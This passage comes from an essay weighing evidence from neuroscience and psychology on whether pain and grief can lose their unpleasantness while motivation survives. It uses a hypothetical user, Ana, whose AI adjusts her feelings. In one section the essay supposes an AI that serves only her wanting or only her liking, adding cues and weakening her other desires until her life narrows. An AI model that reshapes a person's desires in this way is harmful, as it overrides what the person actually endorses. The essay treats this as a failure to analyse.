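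After a nerve injury, activity in the cingulate showed a lasting change. Morphine reversed the change and reduced the affective-motivational behaviour, but did not affect detection or reflexes. Oswell and colleagues then built a gene therapy to act on the same cells. They attached the gene for an artificial "off" receptor to a synthetic version of the DNA that normally switches on the gene for the mu-opioid receptor, morphine's main target. Cells that respond to opioids therefore produced the new receptor, which let a drug quiet those cells on demand. In mice with chronic nerve pain, the therapy worked as morphine had. Penn Medicine reports that it did not affect normal sensation or trigger the reward pathways that can lead to addiction. The team hopes for trials in people but must do more laboratory work first.

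None of this directly shows how a mouse feels. The deep-learning system may detect things that a tired observer would miss, but it still detects only behaviour. A mouse that stops licking its paw may no longer hurt, or it may hurt as before but be indifferent, lacking the drive to do anything about it.

Experiments on rats help a little, because they measure how much the animal values relief. *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions* (Allichon, Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of whether an injured rat comes to prefer a place where it has had pain relief. When researchers blocked opioid receptors in the front of the anterior cingulate, a non-opioid painkiller still removed the rat's oversensitivity to touch, but the rat no longer preferred the place where it had received the drug. When they activated those receptors instead, injured rats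 came to prefer the place even though they reacted to touch and heat as before. It is hard to explain that preference unless something there had felt better to the rats.

These experiments still have a limit that better measurement of behaviour can't remove. Researchers infer a loss of unpleasantness from a loss of protective or relief-seeking behaviour. If a treatment took away a mouse's hurt but left it just as careful as before, as the AI does with Ana, the treatment would appear to have failed in every one of these tests. Animal studies can therefore show that reflexes don't require the affective system, but they could never have found a case in which careful behaviour survived without the hurt.

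Doctors may be able to relieve many patients' chronic pain without removing the pain that protects them. In *Newly identified chronic pain circuit offers pathways to new treatments*, Chrobak describes a mouse study in which silencing one set of cells eased chronic pain but preserved the response to acute pain. A similar treatment would spare people much useless suffering, but it would leave useful pain as unpleasant as ever.

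### An alarm that does not hurt

People who can't feel injuries show how much pain normally protects us. When the surgeon Paul Brand began treating leprosy in India, most doctors thought the disease itself made the flesh rot. Hektoen International (2017) describes how Brand watched patients walk on badly wounded feet and put their hands into live coals without flinching. He came to suspect they were losing fingers and toes because they could not feel small injuries, which then became infected. In *Exploring the health-seeking journeys of individuals affected by leprosy*, a 60-year-old man affected by the disease in Ethiopia explains that he burns or cuts himself without realising it, and that the wounds turn into ulcers and end in amputation.

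A few people are born unable to feel pain, a condition called *congenital insensitivity to pain*. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues studied three families from northern Pakistan and traced one form of the condition to faults in a gene called SCN9A. They had heard of a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals for a street audience. He died after jumping off a roof while playing with friends, before they could examine him. His relatives with the condition could feel touch, warmth and pressure, but all had injured their lips or tongues by biting them.

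People with leprosy or congenital insensitivity to pain lack both the painful sensation and its unpleasantness, so their injuries don't show which of the two they needed. Brand's next project bears on that question. If people mainly need the information, an artificial sensor could supply it, and the unpleasantness would be dispensable. This is the simplest form of replacement, and Brand had good reason to want it to work.

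In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), written with Philip Yancey, Paul Brand describes how his team in the United States made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. A sound or light warned the patient when the pressure became dangerous. The patients understood the signal but often carried on regardless. Someone turning a screwdriver would hear the warning, decide that it was probably a false alarm, and keep turning. The team then replaced the sound with an electric shock to a part of the body that could still feel. Patients responded to the shock, but they switched the system off before doing anything that would trigger it. Brand eventually gave up, and later wrote that if he could choose one gift for people with leprosy, it would be pain.

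In *The Agony of Reason*, Fulkerson and Cohen take this as evidence that suffering motivates people in a way that neutral signals do not. Patients ignored bells and lights until the signals were strong enough to cause suffering. Fulkerson and Cohen add in a footnote that even then, patients acted to silence the alarm, not to avoid injury.

That footnote weakens the case for unpleasantness more than it may seem to. The painful signal failed too, in its case because patients could turn it off. People also want to be rid of ordinary pain, which is why they buy painkillers, but it protects them because the quickest way to end it is usually to stop doing the harmful thing. If people could switch off natural pain, many would probably do so before a task they expected to hurt. So the experiment suggests that a warning has to be hard to override, and unpleasantness alone did not ensure this.

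Brand's signals also had faults unrelated to how they felt. The sensors were unreliable, so it was sometimes sensible to ignore them. Most of us would ignore a smoke detector that goes off whenever somebody makes toast, even if we were very afraid of fire. The warning also came from an earpiece or a lamp instead of the hand that was in danger, and the patients were adults with long-standing habits.

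The most important limitation is that Brand tested a *signal*, while Yudkowsky proposed an *urge*. Patients who see a warning light know that their hand is in danger, but they still have to decide what to do about it. An urge would make them want to let go. Many urges hardly hurt, such as the urge to scratch a mild itch or look at someone who has just entered the room, yet they can be hard to resist. Engineers in the 1970s could not have built a device that produced an urge to put down a screwdriver, so Brand's failure leaves this kind of replacement untested.

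A system can also protect people without motivating them. *A hybrid sensory feedback system for thermal nociceptive warning and protection* describes a prosthetic hand that predicts when an object will become dangerously hot and warns the user. In tests, amputees let go of the object themselves, and an artificial withdrawal reflex could back them up. Their letting go is only weak evidence against Brand, because people are more attentive in a laboratory than when fixing a shelf at home. The reflex is more interesting because it works even if the user ignores the warning. But automatic movement can't replace actions that depend on the person's own motives, because if an AI moved Ana's legs to the cemetery every Sunday, we would hardly say that she was visiting her sister.

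### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, who went back to work the day after her first husband's funeral, is the most hopeful case for people who want to do without unpleasant feelings. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes her medical history. When surgeons replaced her hip at 65, the joint had badly degenerated, but she had reported no pain from it. After the operation she rated her pain at 0 out of 10, apart from a single 1 on the first evening. At 66 she had an operation on her thumb joint that is usually very painful afterwards. After the operation she rated her pain at 0 until she went home the next day, and she took nothing stronger than paracetamol, even when the nerve block had worn off.

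She scored 0 out of 21 on a standard anxiety questionnaire and 0 on a depression questionnaire. She told the researchers that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Astral Codex Ten describes the rest of her life as remarkably ordinary. She taught children with special needs and was known for her kindness and patience with the difficult ones. She has married twice, gets on well with her two children, holds strong political opinions and goes to protests. She seems to have managed work and family life with very few unpleasant feelings.

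She has been less successful at protecting her body. She has often cut and burned herself, and has often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh. She reports that her wounds heal quickly and leave little or no scar, but the doctors who examined her found multiple scars on her arms and the backs of her hands. Unlike Brand's patients, she does act on a painless warning, the smell of burning, presumably because it is almost never a false alarm. But the smell comes too late to prevent the burn.

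Habib and colleagues attribute Cameron's condition to two genetic variants. The FAAH gene makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron has a common variant of this gene that makes the enzyme less active. She also lacks about 8,000 letters of DNA nearby, in a stretch that the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than the average of four other people, and roughly three times as much of two related substances. Her son, who has the deletion but not the common variant, is also less sensitive to pain than most people, though more sensitive than his mother. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues reproduced the deletion in human cells and found that it cut the FAAH gene's output by about half.

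The deletion therefore does something to FAAH, but it may not explain why Cameron feels so little pain or worry. Astral Codex Ten reports that an informal analysis of the UK Biobank, a large database of genes and health, found a few people who had both the deletion and the common FAAH variant, as Cameron does, but no unusual resistance to pain. A rough calculation raises the same doubt. Habib and colleagues found the deletion in one man among about 2,500 people in a genetic database, and 26% of copies of the FAAH gene have the common variant. At those rates, about one person in 10,000 should share Cameron's combination, or some 7,000 people in Britain. An estimate based on one man could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even 700 Britons who felt no pain or worry would be hard to overlook. Habib and colleagues would reply that doctors do overlook such people, since nobody noticed Cameron's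 condition until she was 66.

Drugs that block the FAAH enzyme should imitate her condition if the theory is right, but trial results so far have been disappointing. In a 2012 trial in people with knee arthritis, one such drug blocked nearly all of the enzyme's activity but did not relieve their pain. In a 2016 trial of another, one volunteer died and five went to hospital, which Mikaeili and colleagues attribute to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH. NeuRA's *New psychiatric treatments to boost brain 'bliss molecule' not yet delivering*, from June 2026, summarises a review of ten trials for psychiatric conditions, eight of which were completed. Most of the drugs are still in the earliest phase of testing, and the two that went further had mixed results and limited benefit. These findings make it less likely that low FAAH activity fully explains why she feels no pain after surgery.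 They don't refute the theory, because taking a drug for a few weeks may not have the same effect as carrying a genetic variant for life.

For Ana's case, what Cameron lacks matters more than which gene is responsible. Tests showed that her hands and feet were less sensitive to painful heat, so she seems to have lost part of the sensation as well as the distress. She has also long had memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence. Her calm is harder to assess. The anxiety questionnaire covers only the previous two weeks, and plenty of people with ordinary genes score 0 on it, so the evidence that she has been free of fear all her life is mainly her own account. If that account is accurate, she is a good example of how someone can keep a job, a family and a conscience with very little distress. But because she has always been like this, she had decades to learn other ways of managing,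 whereas Ana would have to start at once.

### Which behaviour survives

Reflexes survive better than other protective behaviour when pain stops hurting. Mice still jerk their paws away under treatments that stop them from tending an injury or trying to escape. The patients with pain asymbolia were an exception because they hardly flinched, but they may have lost more than the unpleasantness of pain.

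Deliberate action can also survive if people learn of the danger in time and have another reason to respond to it. Cameron deals with a burn once she smells it. Knowing about the danger was not enough for Brand's patients, who understood what their alarms meant but cared more about finishing the job.

Unplanned protective behaviour is most at risk. People with working nerves shift their weight off a sore foot without thinking, and they learn from one bad experience to avoid a hot pipe. The mice with silenced cells were poor at this sort of learning, and people with leprosy lose the constant small adjustments. But people with leprosy have also lost sensation, and with the mice we have to infer the loss of unpleasantness from the loss of protective behaviour itself. No study has removed all the unpleasantness from people's pain, left the sensation intact, and followed them through several months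 of ordinary life.

Ana's visits to the cemetery are deliberate, like taking a hand off the stove on smelling burning, rather than automatic, like shifting weight off a sore foot. She knows why she goes, she has a fixed day for it, and she doesn't need to react quickly. If her reasons still move her, she could probably keep visiting without the hurt. But she might be worse at things she hasn't planned, such as noticing on a busy day that it is her sister's birthday, or that her sister's son has stopped answering his phone.

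## Can people want what they do not like?

If Ana no longer hurts, something else has to motivate her to visit the cemetery on Sundays. Since the late 1980s, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, two psychologists at the University of Michigan, have argued that the brain makes people want things by one process and enjoy them by another. If they are right, an urge could outlast the feeling that used to go with it. This gives some reason to doubt the natural assumption that people pursue things only because having them feels good or lacking them feels bad.

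### Dopamine and pleasure

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Addictive drugs act on the dopamine system, and drugs that block dopamine make animals gradually stop working for food. The neuroscientist Roy Wise pointed out that the animals give up much as they do when the food stops arriving, as if eating had lost its pleasure. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recalls that this evidence had mostly convinced him until his own experiments contradicted the theory.

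An animal that stops working for food may no longer enjoy it, or may enjoy it as much as ever but have lost the motivation to get it. To tell which, researchers need a measure of enjoyment that doesn't depend on effort. Berridge's group used facial expressions. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. In the *taste-reactivity* method, experimenters run a solution into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube, so the rat tastes it without having to do anything. They count tongue protrusions and paw licks as signs of liking, and gapes and headshakes as signs of disgust.

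In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe using a nerve poison to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in the brain areas most important for reward in rats. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. But when sugar water ran into their mouths, their facial reactions showed as much liking as those of normal rats. These reactions could also change. The rats could learn to dislike a sweet taste through taste-aversion training, and a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their liking.

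In the reverse experiment, electrical stimulation that released dopamine made rats eat avidly but did not increase their signs of liking. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine produces *wanting*, or incentive salience, which is the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts. This is narrower than the everyday sense of wanting. A person may want to retire at sixty without feeling any pull, while the smell from a bakery can produce a brief, strong pull in someone who has just had lunch. Their further claim in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), that dopamine is not responsible for learning about rewards, is much more contested.

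Liking seems to depend on a smaller system. Berridge's group found several "hedonic hotspots" in the rat brain, each about a cubic millimetre, where opioids and some other substances, but not dopamine, double or triple the signs of liking. Berridge suggests this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

### The salt lever

If wanting were just the memory of past pleasure, an animal could not want something it had only ever found disgusting. Berridge and Mike Robinson, who is not the Robinson of the addiction theory, tested this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). A metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, and then water three times as salty as the sea flowed into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar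 lever and backed away from the salt lever, sometimes as far as the opposite wall.

One night the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The rats approached it the first time it appeared that day, then sniffed, grasped and gnawed it, and they pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase. Salt that strong had always tasted disgusting to them, so they can't have been remembering a pleasure. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the lever attracted them much less.

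However, this is not a clean case of wanting without liking. The rats had never liked the salt water before, but more than 80% of them also showed signs of liking towards the end of the lever's appearances, and they liked the salt water when it flowed. Dopamine's role is also uncertain. Mike Robinson and Berridge found raised activity in dopamine-related brain regions, but in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a 2019 rat study, researchers blocked dopamine receptors in one of the main regions and saw no change in the appetite for salt.

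### Reading a rat's face

The claim that these rats liked or disliked anything rests on their facial expressions. These expressions depend on more than the solution's chemistry, since the same salt water made the rats gape on one day and lick their lips on another. But in 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren found that rats still make these expressions after an operation that disconnects the forebrain from the brainstem. If the brainstem can produce licking in response to sugar without the forebrain, licking is weak evidence that a rat feels pleasure.

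The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux goes further and assumes, until somebody shows otherwise, that animals react to threats without feeling anything. Berridge replies that this is a double standard, because nobody can be certain what another person feels either. He also argues that emotional reactions can be unconscious even in people. In one experiment, thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Happy faces led them to drink more and offer more money for a drink, and angry faces had the opposite effect, but neither changed how they rated their mood.

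That experiment supports Berridge against anyone who thinks every emotion must be felt. It also makes the rat results harder to interpret, because if people can have such a reaction unconsciously, rats might too. Berridge accepts this and puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means the reaction, whether or not anyone feels it. The feeling is what matters for Ana, so evidence from people who can describe their feelings should count for more.

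### What people report

*Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites two experiments, by Brauer and de Wit and by Leyton and colleagues, as evidence that less dopamine reduces desire for a drug but not euphoria. Writers on this subject often cite the two together, but neither experiment fits that description very well.

Brauer and de Wit (1997), in *High-Dose Pimozide Does Not Block Amphetamine-Induced Euphoria in Normal Volunteers*, gave 12 people amphetamine with or without pimozide, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. Pimozide did not consistently reduce amphetamine's effects. Taken alone, though, it moved ratings of elation and vigour in the opposite direction to amphetamine. They mention no measure of wanting in their summary.

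In 2007 Leyton and colleagues gave 14 healthy men amphetamine on three days. On two of them, the men first drank a mixture that lacked the amino acids from which the body makes dopamine. This lowered neither their euphoria nor their ratings of how much they would like the drug again. But in a game, they pressed a button at the wrong moments more often when correct presses won them ten cents, though not when correct presses saved them from losing ten cents. A drug that the body turns into dopamine prevented the errors. This suggests that dopamine helps people respond to signs of reward, which is close to wanting but is not a reported desire. An earlier experiment with cocaine fits the standard description better, because the same kind of depletion reduced craving but not how much the drug lifted mood.

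Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, provides further evidence. Patients who have become apathetic about food and other rewards still rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as healthy people do. Extra dopamine does not reliably produce pleasure either. *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood in Healthy Human Volunteers* found no effect on positive mood, and neither did most of the earlier experiments it lists, which used other drugs that act on dopamine.

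Some results challenge the separation of wanting from liking. *Behavioral Effects of Stimulated Dopamine Release and D2-like Receptor Displacement*, a 2025 study of people with Parkinson's, linked amphetamine's lift to mood to dopamine activity in the ventral striatum, a region that Berridge associates mainly with wanting. Amphetamine also affects other brain chemicals, so this link cannot show that dopamine caused the better mood. Molla, DeBrosse and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of methamphetamine on two measures of reward*, note that researchers still know little about how measures of reward relate to one another. The human evidence is good enough to reject the idea that dopamine is simply pleasure, but weaker on whether wanting can fall while everything else about a reward stays the same.

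### Addiction

Terry Robinson and Berridge have applied the distinction mainly to addiction. Their theory starts from *sensitisation*, in which repeated bingeing on a drug makes some people's dopamine systems react more and more strongly to the drug and its cues. The change can last for years. If dopamine produces wanting but not liking, these people will want the drug more and more without enjoying it more. This would explain why someone who has been through withdrawal and feels well may relapse months later at the sight of a street corner they associate with the drug.

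In addiction, wanting usually outgrows liking, and the liking disappears in only a few people. The theory does not require addicts to stop enjoying their drug, though people often describe it that way. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who became addicted wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady.

The closest thing to wanting without liking comes from an experiment in which cocaine users chose between two buttons. One delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too weak for them to feel. The users said that both were worthless and that they had been trying them equally, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more often. Drugs for Parkinson's disease that stimulate dopamine receptors have a more damaging effect of this sort. Up to 45% of patients on them may develop strong new urges, which can become compulsive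 gambling, shopping or sex. Patients who take far more of their medication than prescribed don't seem to like it more than other patients do.

Other researchers variously think that people take drugs mainly to escape the misery of withdrawal, out of habit, or by ordinary choice. Robinson and Berridge reply that withdrawal fades within weeks but the risk of relapse doesn't, and that a person who has to find money and a new dealer every day is not acting out of habit. They concede that addicts can often choose to resist, but say that few can resist every time. In their review, though, they are defending their own theory, and some human results fit that theory badly. In *Amphetamine Sensitization Alters Reward Processing in the Human Striatum and Amygdala*, repeated doses made healthy volunteers feel the drug more strongly but did not make them respond any faster for rewards. If only wanting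 grew, one might have expected the reverse, although reaction time is a crude measure of wanting.

Wanting without liking also occurs in milder forms. In an unpublished draft, *Liking versus Wanting*, Carruthers describes taking a break from writing to play solitaire. He decides that this game will be the last, then finds himself starting another, although he is bored and does not expect to enjoy winning. He concludes that while we set some goals by imagining the options and picking the one that feels best, part of the brain's reward system can also set a goal directly, without any good or bad feeling about the result. So Ana might still find herself putting on her coat even if she felt no pang.

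### Does dislike divide in the same way?

These experiments mostly concern rewards, whereas Ana's AI removes a hurt. Replacement can work for her only if wanting has a negative counterpart that does not itself hurt. The philosopher Adam Shriver argued in 2014 that pleasure can be separated from motivation, but that pain's power to seize attention and drive people to make it stop may not be separable from its unpleasantness. According to the forum essay, which reports his view, the question is unsettled.

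If Shriver is right, an AI that removed the unpleasantness of a pain would also remove the urge to act on it, and any urge strong enough to take over might hurt. The mice with silenced amygdala cells seem to fit this view, but that experiment had no measure like the rats' facial expressions, which Berridge used as a sign of liking that did not depend on whether the rats sought the food.

Berridge thinks threats have their own kind of salience. His evidence is what he calls a "desire-dread" keyboard in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. When his group injected a drug at the front of one part of it, rats ate two to four times as much as usual. When they injected the same drug at the back, tame rats bit or scrambled to get away when someone gently tried to pick them up. Both effects needed dopamine. At many points in between, the effect depended on the surroundings,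 so an injection that caused eating in a dark, quiet room caused fear in a bright, noisy one.

So the brain can generate dread with much of the same machinery that it uses for desire. This is some evidence against Shriver, because it suggests that the push away from a threat has its own mechanism. One of the drugs produced fear without making the rats gape at sugar in disgust, while another produced both, so fear can occur without disgust. These results don't show that the dread was painless. A rat that bites and scrambles may well be terrified, even if sugar still tastes good to it.

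In another experiment, researchers stimulated part of a rat's amygdala whenever it met a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Normal rats leave such a rod alone after a touch or two, but these rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The stimulation does not seem to make shocks any less unpleasant, so something can attract even while it hurts. Ana would need the opposite, a motivation that remains after the hurt has gone, and none of these experiments has produced one.

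Hunger gives more reason for hope. Berridge reviews evidence that it works mostly by making food more attractive, rather than by driving animals to eat to escape an unpleasant state, as psychologists used to think. Dogs that received all their calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where milk would go straight into their stomachs, but ran to a place where they could drink it. Severe hunger is certainly unpleasant, but the unpleasantness seems to contribute less to eating than we might suppose. If grief resembles hunger in this respect, Ana's attraction to the grave and the photographs could keep her visiting even if she felt no hurt.

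### Driven or content

Suppose an AI can adjust Ana's wanting and liking separately. On Sunday she can visit the grave, have lunch with her sister's son or stay at home. Each option has two scores out of ten, one for how strongly she wants it and one for how much she would enjoy it. Visiting the grave scores 9 for wanting and 2 for liking, lunch scores 5 and 7, and staying at home scores 1 and 4.

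An AI that serves her wanting will take her to visit the grave. It may also put more photographs around the house, since these cues make her want to go more, and each visit then satisfies a stronger want. Soon she goes on Wednesdays too, and then daily. She can't settle at home, finds little comfort at the grave, and has stopped having lunch with her nephew. She always gets what she most wants, but she is driven and joyless, rather like the Parkinson's patients who gamble compulsively.

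An AI that serves her liking would choose the lunch, which sounds better. But if it can change her feelings, it could more easily raise her enjoyment of staying at home from 4 to 10. To keep her from getting restless, it could also weaken her desire for everything else. Ana would then spend Sunday in her kitchen, perfectly content. If somebody brought her lunch she would enjoy it, but she wouldn't cross the road to get it, much like the rats that licked their lips at sugar but never went looking for it.

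In ordinary life, wanting and liking keep each other in check. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (Campero, 2024) summarises Peter Dayan's model of this as a liking "critic" that judges value and a wanting "actor" that adjusts behaviour. An AI that optimised only wanting or only liking would remove that check.

Ana would probably say that neither result is what she cares about. Berridge and Aldridge use the distinction between decision utility and experienced utility to describe how a craving can distort people's choices, and people who have cravings often describe them the same way. Hedonists would prefer the contented Ana, while philosophers who equate welfare with satisfied desires would have to say whether a mere pull toward something counts as a desire.

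The drinkers in the ten-year study show why wanting and liking are not enough to explain what people care about, even when they coincide. A drinker might crave a drink that he would enjoy, yet sincerely wish to stop drinking. Wanting and liking both favour the drink, so neither can explain that wish. The wish expresses what he endorses, so endorsement is a third candidate for what people care about.

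Endorsement can also be mistaken. Berridge cites evidence that people often invent reasons for their choices and feelings without realising it, so an AI that asked Ana what she approves of might get an explanation she had just made up. Sometimes a craving reflects a need the person doesn't know about. People who run short of salt for the first time may feel slightly ill without knowing what they need, until they come across some salt and crave it by the handful. Endorsement can also be too weak to change behaviour, as when someone sincerely resolves to quit smoking but keeps smoking.

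The most promising arrangement for Ana's visits, then, would be for her to endorse going and for a painless pull to get her out of the house. But she may also endorse the hurt itself, because she thinks her sister's death ought to hurt. An AI could give her a stronger motive to go, but wanting to go more would not make her feel that hurt.

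## What happens to action when people turn down a feeling?

People often turn down their own feelings, for example by telling themselves that an interview doesn't matter much or by taking a pill before a flight. Psychologists call this *emotion regulation*, and some have measured its effects on behaviour as well as mood. They have studied worry, anger, guilt and sadness, which are closer to Ana's grief than the pain of a pinprick is. The main difficulty is that no everyday method changes only the unpleasantness of a feeling.

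### Five chances to change an emotion

James Gross, a psychologist at Stanford University, sorts the methods by when they act. In his *process model*, which *The Impact of Group Emotion Regulation Interventions on Emotion Regulation Ability* summarises, an emotion develops in steps and people can intervene at each one. Suppose Ana's family still has dinner together on her sister's birthday, and Ana dreads it. She has five options:

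- *Situation selection*: she stays at home.
- *Situation modification*: she goes, but asks her brother not to make a speech.
- *Attentional deployment*: he makes the speech anyway, and she concentrates on cutting up her food.
- *Cognitive change*: she tells herself that the speech shows how many people loved her sister.
- *Response modulation*: she is already grieving, so she holds back her tears.

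Gross calls response modulation *response-focused* and the other four strategies *antecedent-focused*, because people use those four before the emotion is under way. *Emotion Regulation in Close Relationships* counts drugs as response-focused too. Ana's AI is also response-focused, since it alters only part of her response.

Most research compares *suppression*, which means hiding an emotion, with *reappraisal*, which means changing how one interprets the situation. According to *Emotion regulation strategies modulate the effect of adverse childhood experiences*, suppression does not change the emotional experience and may even strengthen the bodily reaction. Suppression is almost the opposite of what the AI does, because Ana would look calm and still hurt.

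Reappraisal is the everyday practice closest to decoupling, because it makes an emotion less unpleasant while the person still knows what has happened. But it does this by changing how the person judges what happened. If Ana comes to see her sister's death as a release from illness, she hurts less because the loss now seems less bad. The AI would leave her thinking the loss was as terrible as ever. So when people who reappraise do less about a problem, we can't tell whether they have lost the motivation that came from the bad feeling or have decided that the problem is smaller.

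### When something can be done

Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013), in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*, measured 170 people's ability to reappraise, their recent stress, how much they could control it, and their depression. People who were better at reappraising were less depressed if their stress was beyond their control, but more depressed if they could have controlled it.

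The study's outcome was depression, so it doesn't directly test the natural explanation that someone who is good at feeling fine about a bad job will stay in it. The result is also a correlation, and depression may itself make people worse at dealing with problems they could solve. Association for Psychological Science's *Individuals’ Well-Being Linked With When and How They Manage Emotions* describes a later study with a similar result, in which people who reappraised in situations they could control tended to have lower well-being.

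It is also unclear what it means to be good at reappraisal. Researchers usually measure the ability by questionnaire, by how much people's ratings of their feelings change during a task, or by how much activity in the amygdala falls. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* (Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40 brain-imaging datasets covering 2,175 people and found no common core across the three measures. A finding about "good reappraisers" may therefore depend on which measure was used.

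The distinction between what Ana can and can't control is still useful. Shu et al. (2021) expected that changing the situation would help anxious people more, because they face a threat, and that changing the appraisal would help sad people more, because their loss can't be undone. Their first study, which compared advice with emotional support, found this. Nobody can bring Ana's sister back, so Ana may lose little by feeling better about the death. But when her nephew doesn't answer his phone, she could drive over and knock on his door, so a method that calmed her equally about both might do harm.

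### Political anger

Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2018) looked more directly at action in *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*. They studied 1,552 Hillary Clinton voters in six samples. They suspected that voters who calmed themselves down about Donald Trump's victory would also do less to oppose him.

In all six samples, people who reappraised more had taken less political action, such as protesting, donating or volunteering, or intended to take less. The average standardised coefficient was −0.21, so people one standard deviation above the mean in reappraisal were, on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation below the mean in action. The link was weakest (−0.09, and not significant) when the researchers went back to 145 people after the inauguration and asked what they had done. People who find it easy to calm down about an election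 may already care less about politics, which would produce the same correlation.

The last two studies could address this problem because they were experiments. The researchers showed 600 people a two-minute film about Trump's first 100 days. They told a randomly chosen half to reappraise it, for instance by thinking that in 20 years it would look like "a blip", and told the others to let themselves feel whatever they felt. Reappraisal lowered negative emotion by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Intended political action was slightly higher among the reappraisers, by 0.12 and 0.03 standard deviations. A rough pooling of the two results gives an increase of 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.24, which rules out a large fall in intended action but not a very small one.

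Ford and colleagues still conclude that reappraisal reduces action, because they find an *indirect effect*. In the first experiment, the instruction lowered negative emotion by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of negative emotion went with about 0.3 standard deviations more intended action. They multiply these numbers to get an indirect effect of −0.09. They suggest that something they didn't measure, perhaps resentment at the instruction, offset this by raising action about as much.

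This could be true, but only the first of those numbers comes from random assignment. People who care more about politics probably feel worse about Trump and also protest more, so feeling and action would be correlated even if the feeling didn't cause the action. I put more weight on the simple comparison between the groups, which suggests that people can feel somewhat less bad and still intend to do as much. People may not act on their stated intentions, though in an earlier sample intentions correlated fairly well (0.64) with later action.

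The instructions also show how much reappraisal differs from decoupling. One suggested thought was that Trump "is trying to protect the country". Anyone who comes to believe that has a new opinion about Trump as well as a milder feeling. Ford and colleagues cite an experiment in which reappraisal made American conservatives more supportive of same-sex marriage. An AI that changed Ana's convictions while easing her grief would have done much more than she asked.

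Some experiments with money have recorded what people do, not only what they intend. In an *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Ford and colleagues report that receivers who reappraised accepted more unfair offers, presumably because they were less outraged. In a related experiment, proposers who reappraised made more unfair offers because they felt less guilt and remorse. So a method that makes guilt easier to bear may lead people to treat others less fairly. But the proposers may also have persuaded themselves that unfairness doesn't matter in a game, which would change how they interpreted the situation as well as how they felt.

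### Two diaries

For *The Political is Personal* (2023), Ford's group surveyed about 200 Americans every evening for two weeks, and about 800 others every evening for three weeks in late 2019, during the impeachment investigation of Trump. In each survey, participants described a political event they had been thinking about, how it made them feel and how well they had managed the feeling.

On days when people reappraised more successfully than usual, they felt less negative emotion, had slightly better well-being and were slightly less motivated to act. Motivation was 0.07 points lower for each extra point of success in the first diary and 0.02 points lower in the second. When the researchers also accounted for distraction and suppression, the difference in the second diary shrank to 0.01 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Because they compared each person with themselves, lasting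 differences in political interest can't explain the result. The day's news might explain it, because a minor scandal is easier to feel calm about than a major one and also gives people less reason to act.

The second diary also measured *acceptance*, letting a feeling be without trying to change it. People who managed this had slightly better well-being and no less motivation. The University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress* reports that Ford recommends acceptance to people who want to stay politically active. The finding doesn't show that removal would be harmless, because successful acceptance did not reliably go with less negative emotion in the diary. Acceptance looks more like a mild form of indifference than like removal.

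The group then ran an experiment with 1,277 people, some of whom had to reappraise, distract themselves or accept their feelings while watching political news. The indirect effects on motivation again have the weakness I described above. They were much smaller for acceptance than for reappraisal, as one would expect if acceptance changes the feeling less.

Newer work does not clearly confirm the trade-off. *The Hidden Cost of Control* found that reappraisal, in the words of its full title, "promotes action but preserves distress over time", which is nearly the reverse of Ford's result. But it involved only 33 students whose parents had divorced, and "action" meant moving a computer mouse in a lab task, so it tells us little about protest or family duty. Dolan (2026), in *Why do people protest?*, reports on a review of 60 years of research in which social connections and political interest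 explained protest better than anger or personal grievances did. Ford and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis in which negative emotion predicted political action better than merely believing something was unjust. Both findings may be right, since they compare emotion with different things. Some people would presumably keep marching without much anger as long as their friends kept inviting them, and Ana's nephew may keep inviting her.

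### Antidepressants and blunted feelings

A drug avoids one problem with reappraisal because it doesn't give the patient a new thought about the situation. Many people who take selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the usual drugs for depression, report *emotional blunting*, in which good and bad feelings both weaken. *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, a 2026 review, reports that estimates usually range from 40% to over 60% of patients. Most of these figures come from surveys, which may attract people with complaints.

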